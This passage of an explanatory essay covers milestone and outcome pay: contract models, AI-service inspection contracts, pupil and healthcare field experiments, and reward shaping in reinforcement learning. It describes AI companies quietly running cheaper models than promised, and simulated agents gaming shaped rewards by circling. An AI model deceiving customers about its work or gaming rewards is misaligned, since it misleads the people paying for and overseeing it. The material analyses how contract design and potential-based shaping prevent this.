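and a student who never works expects 0.1t. Early work is the better choice when 0.81t is at least 1.8, so the teacher has to pay about 2.22. The program then works with probability 0.91, and the teacher's profit is 0.91 × (5 − 2.22), or about 2.53. Paying 2.86 would buy the late effort as well, but would cut the profit to 2.10.

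Now add a payment s for passing the mid-term. The student works early if

0.9s + 0.81t ≥ 1.8

and the teacher's profit is

4.55 − 0.9s − 0.91t

where 4.55 is the 0.91 chance of success multiplied by 5. Zhang and Fang illustrate the pay-halfway contract with s = 2 and t = 0.1, which gives the teacher 2.66. They offer this mix as an example, not as the best one. The teacher does better still by dropping the 0.1 and paying 2 at the mid-term alone, for a profit of 2.75. (At exactly 2, the student is indifferent between working and not working. The theory assumes that ties go the teacher's way, and in practice a slightly larger payment would settle it.)

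Outcome pay does worse because an idle student sometimes succeeds by luck. If the teacher pays no more than it takes to make the student work, the teacher's profit is 2.75 − 0.1t. A student who does nothing still collects t one time in ten, and the teacher must leave a student who works at least as well off as one who doesn't. Mid-term pay avoids this problem because an idle student can never pass the mid-term. If idle students never succeeded, outcome pay and mid-term pay would both give the teacher 2.70, and the mid-term would be unnecessary.

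### Faking the mid-term

In Zhang and Fang's example, only a student who worked can pass the presentation, but real presentations are easier to pass without working. The variation below and its figures are not from their paper.

Suppose the student can also prepare a slick demonstration of a program that doesn't really work, a case of substitute satisfaction. The demonstration costs 0.5 and passes with probability 0.9, the same as honest work. The program then succeeds with probability only 0.1, whatever the student does afterwards.

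Paying 2 at the mid-term alone now loses the teacher money. Faking earns the student 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.30 on average, while honest work earns nothing after its cost, so the student fakes. The teacher then pays 1.80 on average for a program worth 0.50, a loss of 1.30. Outcome pay is unaffected. If the teacher pays 2.22 for a working program, faking would lose the student about 0.28, so the student works and the teacher still makes 2.53.

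The best mix has to satisfy two constraints. Honest work must pay at least as well as doing nothing, as before:

0.9s + 0.81t ≥ 1.8

It must also pay at least as well as faking:

0.9s + 0.91t − 1.8 ≥ 0.9s + 0.1t − 0.5

The mid-term payment appears on both sides of the second constraint and cancels, because the fake passes as often as honest work does. What remains is

0.81t ≥ 1.3

so only the payment for success can deter faking, and it has to be at least 1.3/0.81, or about 1.60. The teacher wants t as small as possible, because each unit of it costs 0.1 in profit. Setting 0.81t to 1.3 in the first constraint leaves 0.9s = 0.5, so s is about 0.56. The profit is 4.55 − 0.50 − 1.46, or about 2.59.

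At these values, the expected mid-term payment for a fake is 0.5, which equals the cost of producing it. If a fake costs k and passes with probability p, the teacher can pay at most k/p at the mid-term. An examiner who let only 45 per cent of fakes through would raise that limit from 0.56 to 1.11 and the profit to 2.65. If only a quarter of fakes passed, the teacher could safely go back to paying 2 at the mid-term and nothing at the end.

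| Contract | Profit if nobody can fake | Profit if the student can fake |
|---|---|---|
| 2.22 for success | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 2 for passing, 0.1 for success | 2.66 | −1.31 |
| 2 for passing | 2.75 | −1.30 |
| 0.56 for passing, 1.60 for success | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| End the project after a fail; 2 for success | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 2 for passing and succeeding, nothing for either alone | 2.75 | 2.75 |

The mix earns the teacher only 0.06 more than outcome pay, which is a small gain from running a mid-term. The contracts in the last two rows do better because they make later pay conditional on passing the mid-term. A faker would both pass and succeed only 9 times in 100, and so would expect to earn 0.18 for an outlay of 0.5. Zhang and Fang's pay-halfway form doesn't cover paying only for a pass and a success together, because it adds separate payments for the state and the outcome.

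Both contracts have practical drawbacks. The student gets no money until the end, which would not work for a builder who has to buy timber. Ending the project after a fail is also a threat the teacher would rather not carry out, because letting the student continue costs nothing and might still produce a working program. If the student expects the teacher to relent, working early earns 0.02 on average and doing nothing earns 0.20, so the student does nothing.

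### Adaptive contracts and inspection

Stricter examination makes early payments safer but costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who sees a cheap, rough signal first and then decides whether to buy a closer inspection. An *adaptive contract* specifies which signals lead to an inspection, what the agent earns without one, and what it earns for each inspection result.

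In Saig and colleagues' main application, the agent is a company that answers questions with a language model. The customer wants the company to run its best model but sees only the answers and cannot tell which model wrote them, so the company could save money by quietly using a cheaper one. Checking every answer would expose this over time, but the checks can cost more than they are worth. In one example, good work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2 to the principal, but the only way to verify it costs another 1, so the principal gains nothing.

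Saig and colleagues' experiment used data from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts with judgements of how well different models answered them. The company could choose between three OpenAI models, all well behind today's best. The cheap signal was whether the answer reached 250 characters. An inspection cost $0.30, the price of having a person compare the answer with one from another model, GPT-4 Turbo. An answer that won the comparison was worth $2 to the customer.

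Under the best adaptive contract, the customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it. The customer inspects every short answer and pays $0.47 if it wins the comparison and nothing if it loses. Saig and colleagues publish the probabilities and costs needed to check what the company earns from each model.

| Per answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are short | 21% | 10% | 11% |
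| Share of short answers that win | 22% | 39% | 46% |
| Company's expected pay | 4.54¢ | 4.53¢ | 5.05¢ |
| Cost of running the model | 0.03¢ | 0.03¢ | 0.47¢ |
| Company's margin | 4.51¢ | 4.50¢ | 4.58¢ |
| Value to the customer | $0.17 | $0.88 | $1.08 |

GPT-4o is slightly more profitable for the company than the other models, as expected, because an optimal contract pays the company little more than it needs to prefer the best model. The margins are approximate because the published figures are rounded. The $0.47 payment makes the company prefer GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini, which writes short answers about as often but wins with fewer of them. The $0.03 payment deters the company from using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which writes twice as many short answers and would otherwise be the most profitable choice.

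Only 11 per cent of GPT-4o's answers are short, so inspections cost the customer about 3 cents per answer instead of 30. After inspection costs and about 5 cents in pay, the customer keeps roughly $1.00 of the $1.08. This is 14 per cent more than under the best simpler contract, which, as Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen explain, pays according to length alone. The cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, writes long answers slightly more often than GPT-4o, so a customer who paid by length would get GPT-4o mini, whose answers are worth $0.88.

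The size of the gain is uncertain. When Saig and colleagues redrew the set of prompts at random 100 times, the adaptive contract beat the simpler ones in about 90 per cent of the draws, by 1.5 to 21 per cent. It cannot do worse than they do on the data used to design it, because the customer can still inspect everything or nothing.

The company in this experiment can choose only which model to run. If it could also control the length of the answers, it would have a reason to keep them short. On average, the company earns more from a short answer than a long one if the short answer has at least a 6.4 per cent chance of winning (0.03 divided by 0.47), and even GPT-3.5 Turbo's short answers won more often than that. The customer would then have to pay for far more inspections. Saig and colleagues did not test this, but a customer should expect short answers once the company has read the contract.

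Saig and colleagues also modelled a company that fixes software bugs, using success rates from SWE-Bench, a collection of real bug reports with tests. The customer runs two tests first and can then pay for eight more. When tests are cheap, the customer buys the extra tests under the best contract if the first two both pass. As tests become more expensive, the customer does better to buy more only if the first two both fail, which is rarer with a good model, and eventually not to buy them at all. Saig and colleagues prove that when the two rounds of tests are independent, the customer needs to pay for only one combination of first result and inspection result.

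Inspecting at random looks cheaper still. In another of the paper's examples, the principal inspects whenever a particular signal appears, at a cost of 1, and pays 16.67 if the result is good. The average bill is 6.60, including 0.60 for inspection. If the principal inspects half as often and pays twice as much, the agent's incentives stay the same and the bill falls to 6.30. Inspecting only one in every hundred times the signal appears lowers the bill to 6.006 but raises the payment for a good result to 1,667. There is no best contract, because the principal can always save a little more by inspecting less often.

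Few agents would accept such a lottery, and few principals could promise the prize. Saig and colleagues therefore consider a rule under which an inspection can lower the agent's pay but never raise it. In this example, the principal's best choice under that rule is to inspect 62.5 per cent of the time, for an average bill of 6.375. If the principal cannot commit to a rate of inspection, the best rate is 52.5 per cent and the bill is 6.315.

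### Progress that only the agent can see

An inspection is useless if the principal cannot judge the evidence. Funders of research and buyers of complex software often have to rely on the agent's own reports of progress. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) cites a 2006 survey in which 86 per cent of software practitioners had encountered false reports.

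In the model, a project needs two breakthroughs, and the principal pays its running costs. The agent can spend the money on the work, which gives a steady chance of a breakthrough, or secretly divert it for private benefit. Only the agent sees the first breakthrough, but everyone sees the second. Paying the agent for reporting the first breakthrough would not work, because an agent who hadn't made it could send the same report.

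A single deadline with a bonus for finishing works poorly too. An agent who still hasn't made the first breakthrough as the deadline approaches has almost no chance of making both in time, and will give up and divert the money. The principal would like to stop funding such an agent, but no agent would admit to having made no progress if that meant immediate dismissal.

Green and Taylor's solution is to reward a report with time instead of money. The principal guarantees funding up to a *soft deadline* and then asks whether the agent has made the first breakthrough. If the agent says yes, it gets a short, fixed period to finish. If it says no, it goes on probation, during which the principal may end the project at any random moment until the agent reports a breakthrough and receives the same fixed period. The agent earns a bonus only if the whole project succeeds.

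Some invented figures show how this deters lying. Suppose honest work produces a breakthrough once a year on average, the project costs 1 a year to run, and success is worth 10. An agent who diverts the money gains 0.5 a year. Green and Taylor's formulas then give a soft deadline of about 2.9 years and a final period of about 1.3 years. During probation, the principal ends the project at a rate that gives an agent without a breakthrough an average of 1.3 years.

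The two periods match so that an agent gains nothing by lying. An agent who falsely reports a breakthrough gets 1.3 years in which to divert money, and one who admits to having none can expect just as long. Green and Taylor call this requirement the *no-false-progress constraint*. An agent who has made the first breakthrough prefers the fixed period because it gives a 73 per cent chance of finishing with no risk of sudden dismissal. With these figures, the project succeeds about 92 per cent of the time.

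They also find that the principal gains by making reports slightly tedious. Even if the paperwork is as tedious for an honest agent as for a liar, the honest agent may finish the project before the soft deadline and never have to do it. A little tedium therefore discourages false reports more than it burdens honest agents, although a lot of it does more harm than good.

No funder is known to dismiss people by lottery, but Green and Taylor see a resemblance in the vague penalties some funders set for late reports. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, warns that an extremely late report puts funding at risk. Their contract also relies on the principal keeping to it, because a principal who secretly preferred to stop every project on probation would soon get no honest reports.

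### When paying only for success is enough

*Financing Innovation with Unobserved Progress* (Hu, 2014) studies nearly the same project without any reports and finds that a bonus for final success can motivate both steps. The principal funds the work until a fixed date. An agent who has made the first breakthrough works to the end, while an agent still without it stops trying some time before the deadline.

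Hu finds that the principal may do better to pay a larger bonus for some late successes than for earlier ones. Only an agent who made the first breakthrough early enough can succeed late in the project, so a large late bonus also rewards the early work that the principal never saw. Hu compares this with start-up founders who receive their shares only after several years.

Hu argues that the principal would earn no more from a contract that used the agent's reports. Green and Taylor reply that this follows from Hu's fixed deadlines, and that reports become valuable once the principal can end a project at random. The principal would earn more in Hu's model if the first breakthrough were visible and the contract could depend on it, and neither paper finds that the principal benefits from being unable to see progress. Visible progress can still be worse for society, because with a fixed outside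 deadline the principal may abandon slow projects that are worth continuing in order to reduce what the agent earns.

Paying only for success is also risky when the customer can leave at any time, as most customers of AI services can. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) consider a company that promises a strong model but could run a cheaper one. Their figures come from a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61 per cent of the tasks at a cost of 27.03, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50 per cent at a cost of 8.05.

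Suppose the customer pays for each success but leaves after the first because they need only one working solution. The company collects one payment whichever model it runs. Reaching that success costs it about 44 on average with Opus and 16 with Sonnet, in the same units, so it runs Sonnet however much the customer pays. Paying only for an unbroken run of successes also fails if the customer leaves at the first failure, because the company then never gets paid.

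Velasevic and colleagues' remedy is to pay one fixed sum when the customer leaves, provided that the record so far is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheaper one. With these success rates, the company gets paid if at least 56 per cent of the tasks succeeded. A customer who leaves at the first failure would therefore pay if two or more successes came before it, which happens 37 per cent of the time with Opus and 25 per cent with Sonnet. If the sum is large enough, the difference in the chance of payment covers the extra cost of the better model, no matter when the customer leaves.

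## Field experiments that paid people for steps or for results

Unlike the student in Zhang and Fang's model, who knows that early work leads to a pass nine times in ten, real pupils don't know the odds, and some may not know how to earn the payment at all. Economists have studied this by randomly offering people different contracts and comparing how they perform. They call the steps *inputs* and the results *outputs*, though an output such as an exam score is usually a proxy too.

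### Maternity care in Karnataka

Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks?*, compared paying maternity-care providers in Karnataka, India, for steps with paying them for results. The outcome that changed most was postpartum haemorrhage, heavy bleeding after birth that is a major cause of mothers' deaths.

J-PAL's *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India* describes an experiment with 135 private rural providers. The researchers offered 38 of them payments for steps in care, from pregnancy through the period after birth, if they did more than a baseline amount. Another 53 could earn payments for results by bringing haemorrhage, sepsis and pre-eclampsia (a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure) below baseline rates, plus a bonus if none of their newborn patients died. The remaining 44 had no incentive contract. Under either contract,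 a provider could earn up to about $2,700, slightly more than 15 per cent of a specialist doctor's salary in the state.

About a year later, the researchers surveyed the providers and 2,895 mothers. Haemorrhage rates were 8.4 percentage points (23 per cent) lower under the step contracts and 7.4 points (20 per cent) lower under the result contracts than in the group with no incentive. Both groups of providers seem to have achieved this in much the same way, for example by giving more of the medicines that reduce bleeding.

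It probably helped that the ways to prevent bleeding were already known. The researchers gave every provider the guidelines of the World Health Organization and the Indian government. Providers offered payment for results could look up what to do, and the researchers knew from the guidelines which steps were worth paying for. The guidelines alone can't explain the improvement, because the comparison group received them too.

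Paying for results cost far more than paying for steps, with providers receiving an average of $1,033 on result contracts and $252 on step contracts. Each percentage-point reduction in haemorrhage cost about $140 per provider under the result contracts and $30 under the step contracts. These figures leave out the cost of checking what providers did. The gap also depends on the rates the researchers chose, and a lower rate for results might have worked just as well.

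Chance may also have raised the payments. Suppose a provider's true haemorrhage rate stays at a baseline of 37 per cent, and the contract pays for each point below the baseline but deducts nothing for points above it. With 21 patients, roughly the number of mothers surveyed per provider, the measured rate will typically be about 10 points above or below the true one. On average, a provider who had changed nothing would then be paid for an improvement of about 4 points.

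The result contracts had no detectable effect on sepsis, pre-eclampsia or newborn deaths. There may have been little room to reduce sepsis, since 99 per cent of providers in the comparison group already used gloves. Providers generally thought that deaths after birth depended more on care at home than on their own work, so the bonus gave them little reason to change.

Providers' skill seemed to matter only under the result contracts. J-PAL reports that haemorrhage fell by 11 points more among patients of providers with advanced training than among patients of less qualified ones. The better-trained providers also seemed more willing to try new ways of delivering care, which paying for a fixed list of steps wouldn't have rewarded. However, the comparison by training splits 53 providers into smaller groups, and Mohanan and colleagues conclude only that the better-qualified providers "may have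 performed better". The same caution applies to J-PAL's finding that result payments worked for less conscientious providers but not for more conscientious ones.

### Paying pupils in three American cities

Schoolchildren have less guidance on how to get results than doctors with a set of guidelines. Fryer (2011), in *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, reports experiments with about 27,000 pupils in 203 schools, roughly half of which offered payments. Pupils in Dallas were paid for a step, reading books, while those in New York and Chicago were paid for test scores or course grades. The outcome in all three cities was learning, which Fryer measured with a separate test that pupils were not paid for.

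| | Dallas | New York | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| School grade | Second | Fourth and seventh | Ninth |
| Trigger | Passing a quiz on a book | Scores on ten tests | Grades in five courses |
| Payment | $2 per book | Up to $25 per test (fourth grade) or $50 (seventh) | $50 for an A, $35 for a B, $20 for a C |
| Schools (offering payment) | 42 (21) | 121 (63) | 40 (20) |
| Pupils | 3,718 | 15,883 | 7,655 |
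| Average earned | $14 | $139 (fourth), $232 (seventh) | $696 |
| Effect on reading | +0.01 | −0.03 (fourth), 0.00 (seventh) | −0.01 |
| Effect on maths | +0.08 | +0.06 (fourth), −0.03 (seventh) | −0.01 |

The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. An effect of 0.15 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. None of the effects in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero, but Fryer designed the experiments to detect effects of 0.15 or more and could easily have missed smaller ones. Smaller effects might still be worth having because the payments were cheap. Fryer calculated that an effect of 0.016 in Chicago would have earned a 5 per cent return.

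The case for paying for steps comes from the Dallas pupils who took the reading test in English, whose scores rose by 0.17. Scores fell by 0.12 among pupils in bilingual classes, who took a different test in Spanish, although that fall could be due to chance. The bilingual pupils had read more books, 15.3 each compared with 9.9. Fryer suspects that reading English books held back the Spanish of the weakest readers, who were getting intensive teaching in Spanish, but he had no definitive test of this. If so, reading books was not a sufficient milestone for those pupils.

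Paying for results didn't reliably improve even the results that triggered payment. Seventh graders in New York did slightly worse on the paid maths tests than pupils who took the same tests without pay. In Chicago, grades rose by about 0.09 standard deviations and pupils passed half a course more on average, though both findings were borderline. Scores on the separate test didn't change, but that test is only loosely related to what Chicago's ninth graders study, and they took it about four months after the payments ended, so it might have missed some real learning.

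In an earlier version of the paper, *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (2010), Fryer stated that payments raise achievement when pupils earn them for inputs but are not effective when tied to outputs. In the 2011 article, he presents this as speculation and asks readers not to generalise beyond the particular schemes. His caution seems right, since Dallas differed from the other cities in the children's ages and tests as well as in what triggered payment. The size of the incentive, at least, doesn't explain the difference in results. Fryer calculates that a pupil who improved by a quarter of a standard deviation would have earned about an extra $14 in Dallas, a similar amount in New York's fourth grade, and over $30 extra in New York's seventh grade or in Chicago.

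### Did the pupils know what to do?

Fryer's best-known explanation is that pupils in New York wanted the money but had no idea how to raise the test scores they were paid for. Second graders in Dallas were paid for reading books, so they only had to know how to read one.

Seven researchers followed twelve New York pupils and their families and observed ten classrooms. The pupils were keen on the paid tests. When one school asked its pupils to propose a new school law, they voted almost unanimously to take the tests every day. But when the researchers asked the pupils after each test how they could earn more next time, all of them found the question hard. They talked about reading the questions more carefully or checking that they had entered their answers correctly. Nobody mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help.

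This is suggestive, but twelve pupils is a small number, and a child who doesn't mention homework may still know that it helps. Fryer considers three other explanations:

- Pupils may have known what to do but lacked the self-control to study for a payment weeks away.
- They may have needed something beyond their control, such as good teaching. Fryer checked whether payments worked better for pupils with more effective teachers. They seemed to in fourth-grade maths, but the pattern reversed in seventh grade.
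- They may have thought the scores were mostly luck. New York's computerised tests gave harder questions to pupils who answered correctly, and some pupils complained about material they hadn't covered. But luck alone doesn't explain why a pupil who knew that studying helps on average wouldn't study.

A comparison between cities can't separate these explanations. Hirshleifer (2021), in *Incentives for Effort or Outputs?*, tested rewards for steps and rewards for results in the same setting, 45 classrooms in Mumbai and Pune where children aged roughly nine to twelve learned maths on tablets. Each unit of the course lasted about six weeks. Pupils worked through practice modules, which gave instant feedback and ended only once a pupil could answer most questions correctly, and then took two tests a few days apart. In some classrooms they earned points towards prizes for progress on the modules,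 in others they earned points for correct answers on the first test, and in the rest they earned no points. Under either scheme, a pupil could earn prizes worth up to about 200 rupees per unit. Nobody earned anything for the second test, which measured the outcome.

| Effect compared with no payment | Paid for modules | Paid for the first test |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the modules | +0.54 | No significant change |
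| First test | +0.52 | +0.37 |
| Second test, never paid | +0.58 | +0.24 |
| Cost of raising one pupil's score by 0.1 | $0.32 | $0.60 |

The pupils paid for modules did at least as well on the first test as the pupils paid for their results on it. On the second test, the modules group's effect of 0.58 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 72nd percentile. The effect of 0.24 for the group paid for test results is not statistically significant in Hirshleifer's main analysis, though the difference between the two groups is. These effects are larger than most in education partly because the test questions came from the same pools as the practice questions. Fryer's pupils took a much broader test, which was less closely related to the steps they took.

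Hirshleifer also sets out the pupil's choice mathematically. Let e be effort on the modules, m(e) the mastery that effort produces, f(m) the test score that mastery produces, and c(e) the cost of the effort to the pupil. If the payment is p for each unit of mastery and q for each unit of test score, the pupil increases effort until

m′(e) × (p + q f′(m)) = c′(e)

The left side is the money gained from a little more effort, and the right side is how burdensome the pupil finds that effort. The payment for mastery, p, enters directly, while the payment for the score, q, is multiplied by f′(m), the extra score that a little more mastery brings. Pupils can't observe f′(m), so they act on what they believe it to be. A pupil who thinks practice makes no difference to the score acts as if f′(m) were zero, so no payment for the score, however large, will lead to more practice.

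Impatience weakens the payment for the score in the same way. As an invented example, suppose a pupil believes practice is half as useful as it really is, and values money at the end of the unit at 70 per cent of money now. These two discounts multiply, so the payment has 35 per cent of its full effect. An observer who saw only effort could not tell an ignorant pupil from an impatient one.

Hirshleifer therefore measured pupils' impatience before the experiment by having them choose between rewards at different dates. About 16 per cent were *present-biased*, meaning they were more impatient about a week's wait starting today than about one starting later. Paying for modules raised these pupils' scores by a further 0.28. But it also worked well for everyone else, so lack of self-control can be only part of the explanation.

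The results also count against the simplest version of Fryer's explanation. Pupils paid for test scores didn't have to work out what to study, because their teachers assigned the modules in class. The project's staff had also explained how the modules worked and why the worked examples were useful. Yet these pupils made no more progress on the modules than unpaid pupils. They may have known that practice helped, but not how much difference more careful practice would make. This weaker version of Fryer's explanation is plausible, but neither experiment establishes it.

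### What writers knew about their readers

Sometimes the agent knows more than the principal about how to produce the result. In *Incentivizing Engagement*, Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (2025) studied freelance writers for a Kenyan news website, which had paid them 100 shillings (about $0.96) for each published article. The website earned money from advertising, so the result it needed was readers, and publishing an article was a step towards attracting them. For five months from September 2017, the researchers randomly assigned 146 writers either to stay on the old contract or to be paid based on how many views their articles got.

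Writers paid by views published 74 per cent fewer articles but attracted 107 per cent more views a day. They spent more time preparing their work, and the website's profits rose. The website probably could not have achieved this by paying for steps, because it would have needed to know in advance which stories people wanted to read. Writers had a better idea of this, perhaps because each writer's profile showed how many views every past article had received. New York's pupils had no such record of which kinds of studying had worked.

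But the website's founders also wanted to provide local news and encourage civic participation. Writers paid by views raised the share of their work about politics by 33 percentage points and cut local reporting by 19 points. The bodies of their articles also became more negative. Views, the payment trigger closest to advertising revenue, were therefore a poor proxy for the founders' other aims, as the multitask problem would suggest.

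The new contract also made writers' pay depend more on luck. Their total earnings fell by 49 per cent, partly because the rate per view didn't make up for the smaller number of articles. Writers who disliked risk published far less, while those who liked it published about as much as before. In a separate group of 71 writers who could choose their contract, only about 31 per cent chose to be paid by views. Many of the others had shown that they could attract readers, so either they misjudged what they would earn or they strongly preferred a predictable income.

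### Choosing steps that are hard to fake

The Kenyan findings support paying for results when the agent knows the job better than the principal does and can bear some bad luck. In Karnataka and in Hirshleifer's classrooms, the principal already had a reliable list of useful steps, and paying for them was cheaper. A principal with such a list still has to make sure that agents can't get paid for completing the steps without real effort.

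Fryer's scheme in Dallas paid children $2 per book, but only after checking that they had read it. They had to score at least 80 per cent on a computer quiz in the school library, and had only one attempt at each quiz, so they couldn't earn another $2 by retaking it. The quizzes didn't guarantee that the books were useful to every child, as the bilingual classes suggest.

Hirshleifer decided against paying pupils for time on the modules, because they could have logged in and done something else. This was sensible, since pupils often played the games that came with the tablets or used the camera. Paying for mastery made it harder to get paid without doing the work, because a pupil had to get eight of the last ten questions right to finish the main part of a module. The software drew questions at random, so copying from a neighbour didn't help much either.

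School attendance is much easier to achieve without any benefit, because a child can sit in a classroom without learning anything. Chao, Dehejia and colleagues (2019), in *Should students be rewarded for attending school regularly?*, discuss a short-term reward scheme for attendance at schools in the slums of Ahmedabad, in western India. Among children who had attended well beforehand, the scheme made no difference to test scores, or to attendance after it ended. Among those who had attended poorly, test scores fell, and so did attendance after the scheme ended. These children also became less interested in the school material and less confident in their own ability. Fryer had looked for a similar loss of interest in the American cities and found little sign of one, so payment doesn't always have this effect, but a principal who stops measuring when the payments stop would miss it when it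 occurs.

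## Simulated agents paid for progress: a bicycle, a boat and a block

The children in Ahmedabad presumably had some idea of what school was for, apart from the prizes. But a simulated agent in training learns only from its reward, so a badly chosen milestone can determine everything it does. In one of the first well-known examples, a simulated bicycle rode in circles.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024), the goal was 1,000 metres away, and one neural network kept the bicycle upright while another steered. A program that keeps falling over will almost never travel that far by chance.

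Randløv and Alstrøm therefore used reward shaping, which comes from animal training. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer rewards the dog first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them.

In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned the reward while approaching the goal for about half of each lap and received no penalty for the other half. This is repeated collection, and further training would not have fixed it because the reward favoured it.

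### Why circling wins

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to an example small enough to work by hand. Four positions are in a row, with the goal just beyond the last. Each step between positions earns a reward of −1, the final step into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. The direct route from the first position takes three steps and then the final one, for a return of 97. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step to the right.

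| | Step right | Step left | One step right and back | Direct route to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Bonus of 3 for going right | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Bonus of 3 for going right, penalty of 3 for going left | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the bonus alone, the agent gains 1 every time it steps right and back. After 212 steps it has collected as much reward as the direct route gives, and it can continue forever. Discounting makes the direct route better only if it is strong enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route is worth about twice as much as circling, but at 0.999 circling is worth nearly five times as much.

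Reducing the bonus to less than 2 would also work here, because each loop would then earn less than its two steps subtract. But a designer can calculate this only because the example has so few positions. Parr describes a robot footballer that earns a reward for reaching the ball and "vibrates" against it, touching it over and over without trying to score. He thinks that carefully scaling the rewards could prevent such failures but is tricky in practice.

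A more dependable remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to take back 3 whenever the agent steps left. A loop then earns the same total as it did before the designer added rewards for progress.

### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form of this remedy. The designer first chooses a *potential*, Φ, which is a function that gives every state a number for how promising it is. In the row of positions, the potentials could be 0, 3, 6 and 9. Whenever an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the agent then receives the bonus

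F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original reward, where γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The designer can choose any potential at all, including a foolish one. The course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, long before anyone applied it to bicycles.

Adding up the bonuses over one episode shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and stops at sₙ. The discounted bonuses are

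[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ enters once as +γΦ(s₁) and once as −γΦ(s₁), so it cancels. The same happens to every state in between, and the whole sum collapses, or *telescopes*, to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because s₀ is the state where the episode starts. If the first term is zero, or shrinks to zero because the episode never ends and γ is below 1, the bonuses add the same total to every route. An agent that circles for an hour therefore collects no more in bonuses than one that rides straight to the goal.

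Klassen also sets out a short proof that covers actions with random results. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. This quantity satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which splits the return into the next reward R and everything after it:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and both add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

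Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the brackets are the original reward plus the bonus, so the new equation is the Bellman equation for the task with the bonus. Its solution is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Subtracting Φ(s) shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. The same relation holds for any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

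People often overstate the theorem's converse, which *Robusta* (2021) reproduces in full. The converse is that if no potential Φ can produce the bonus F, then there is some task (a set of rules for how actions change the state, and an original reward) in which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. This doesn't mean that such a bonus does harm in every task. In the row of positions, a bonus of 1 for going right and 0 for going left isn't potential-based, but the loop still loses 1 and the direct route stays best. If the penalty for each step were only 0.25, the agent would gain by looping.

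A designer who knows the task can therefore sometimes use other bonuses safely. *Reward Shaping* calls the converse partial for the related reason that Ng and colleagues allowed for any possible rules of movement. The notes credit *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) with a similar converse that assumes less about these rules.

### Rewarding numbered flags safely

Ng and colleagues' own experiments included a task with explicit milestones. An agent on a square grid must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The reward for each step is −1, and the state includes the number of flags collected so far. In a simpler version without flags, a move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise.

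Klassen gives the potential they used as

Φ = −t × (5 − k − 0.5) / 5

where k is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The formula treats the four flags and the goal as five equal legs of a journey, and the 0.5 places the agent halfway along its current leg. The result is a rough guess at the cost still to come.

If t is set at 50 for illustration, the potential starts at −45, rises to −35, −25, −15 and −5 as the agent reaches each flag, and is 0 at the goal. Each flag therefore earns a bonus of 10, and the goal earns a further 5. The agent collects a total of 45 on every completed run, whatever route it takes, so the bonuses give it no reason to prefer one completed run over another. It can't collect twice for the same flag, because the count of flags reached never goes down.

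In this task, this works much the same as giving a fixed reward for each milestone, because there is no discounting and the agent can't reach the goal without all four flags. When some successful routes skip a milestone, a fixed reward and a potential have very different effects.

### Why even a one-time bonus can change behaviour

Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, with a discount factor of 0.95. The direct route takes five steps and has a return of 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. A longer route takes nine steps, and on the third the agent picks up a key it doesn't need. This route has a return of 0.95⁸, or about 0.66.

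The designer, who thinks the key is necessary, adds a one-time bonus of 0.3 for picking it up. The detour is now worth 0.27 + 0.66 = 0.93, so the agent should take it. The agent collects the bonus only once and finishes the task, but it still behaves worse than it would have without the bonus.

A potential of 0.3 for holding the key, and zero otherwise, has no such effect. The agent earns 0.285 (0.95 × 0.3) when it picks up the key. It then loses 0.015 on each step while it holds the key, because the potential stays at 0.3 but the bonus discounts the new potential before subtracting the old one. It loses 0.3 on reaching the exit, where the potential is zero again. After discounting, these amounts cancel exactly, so the detour is again worth 0.66.

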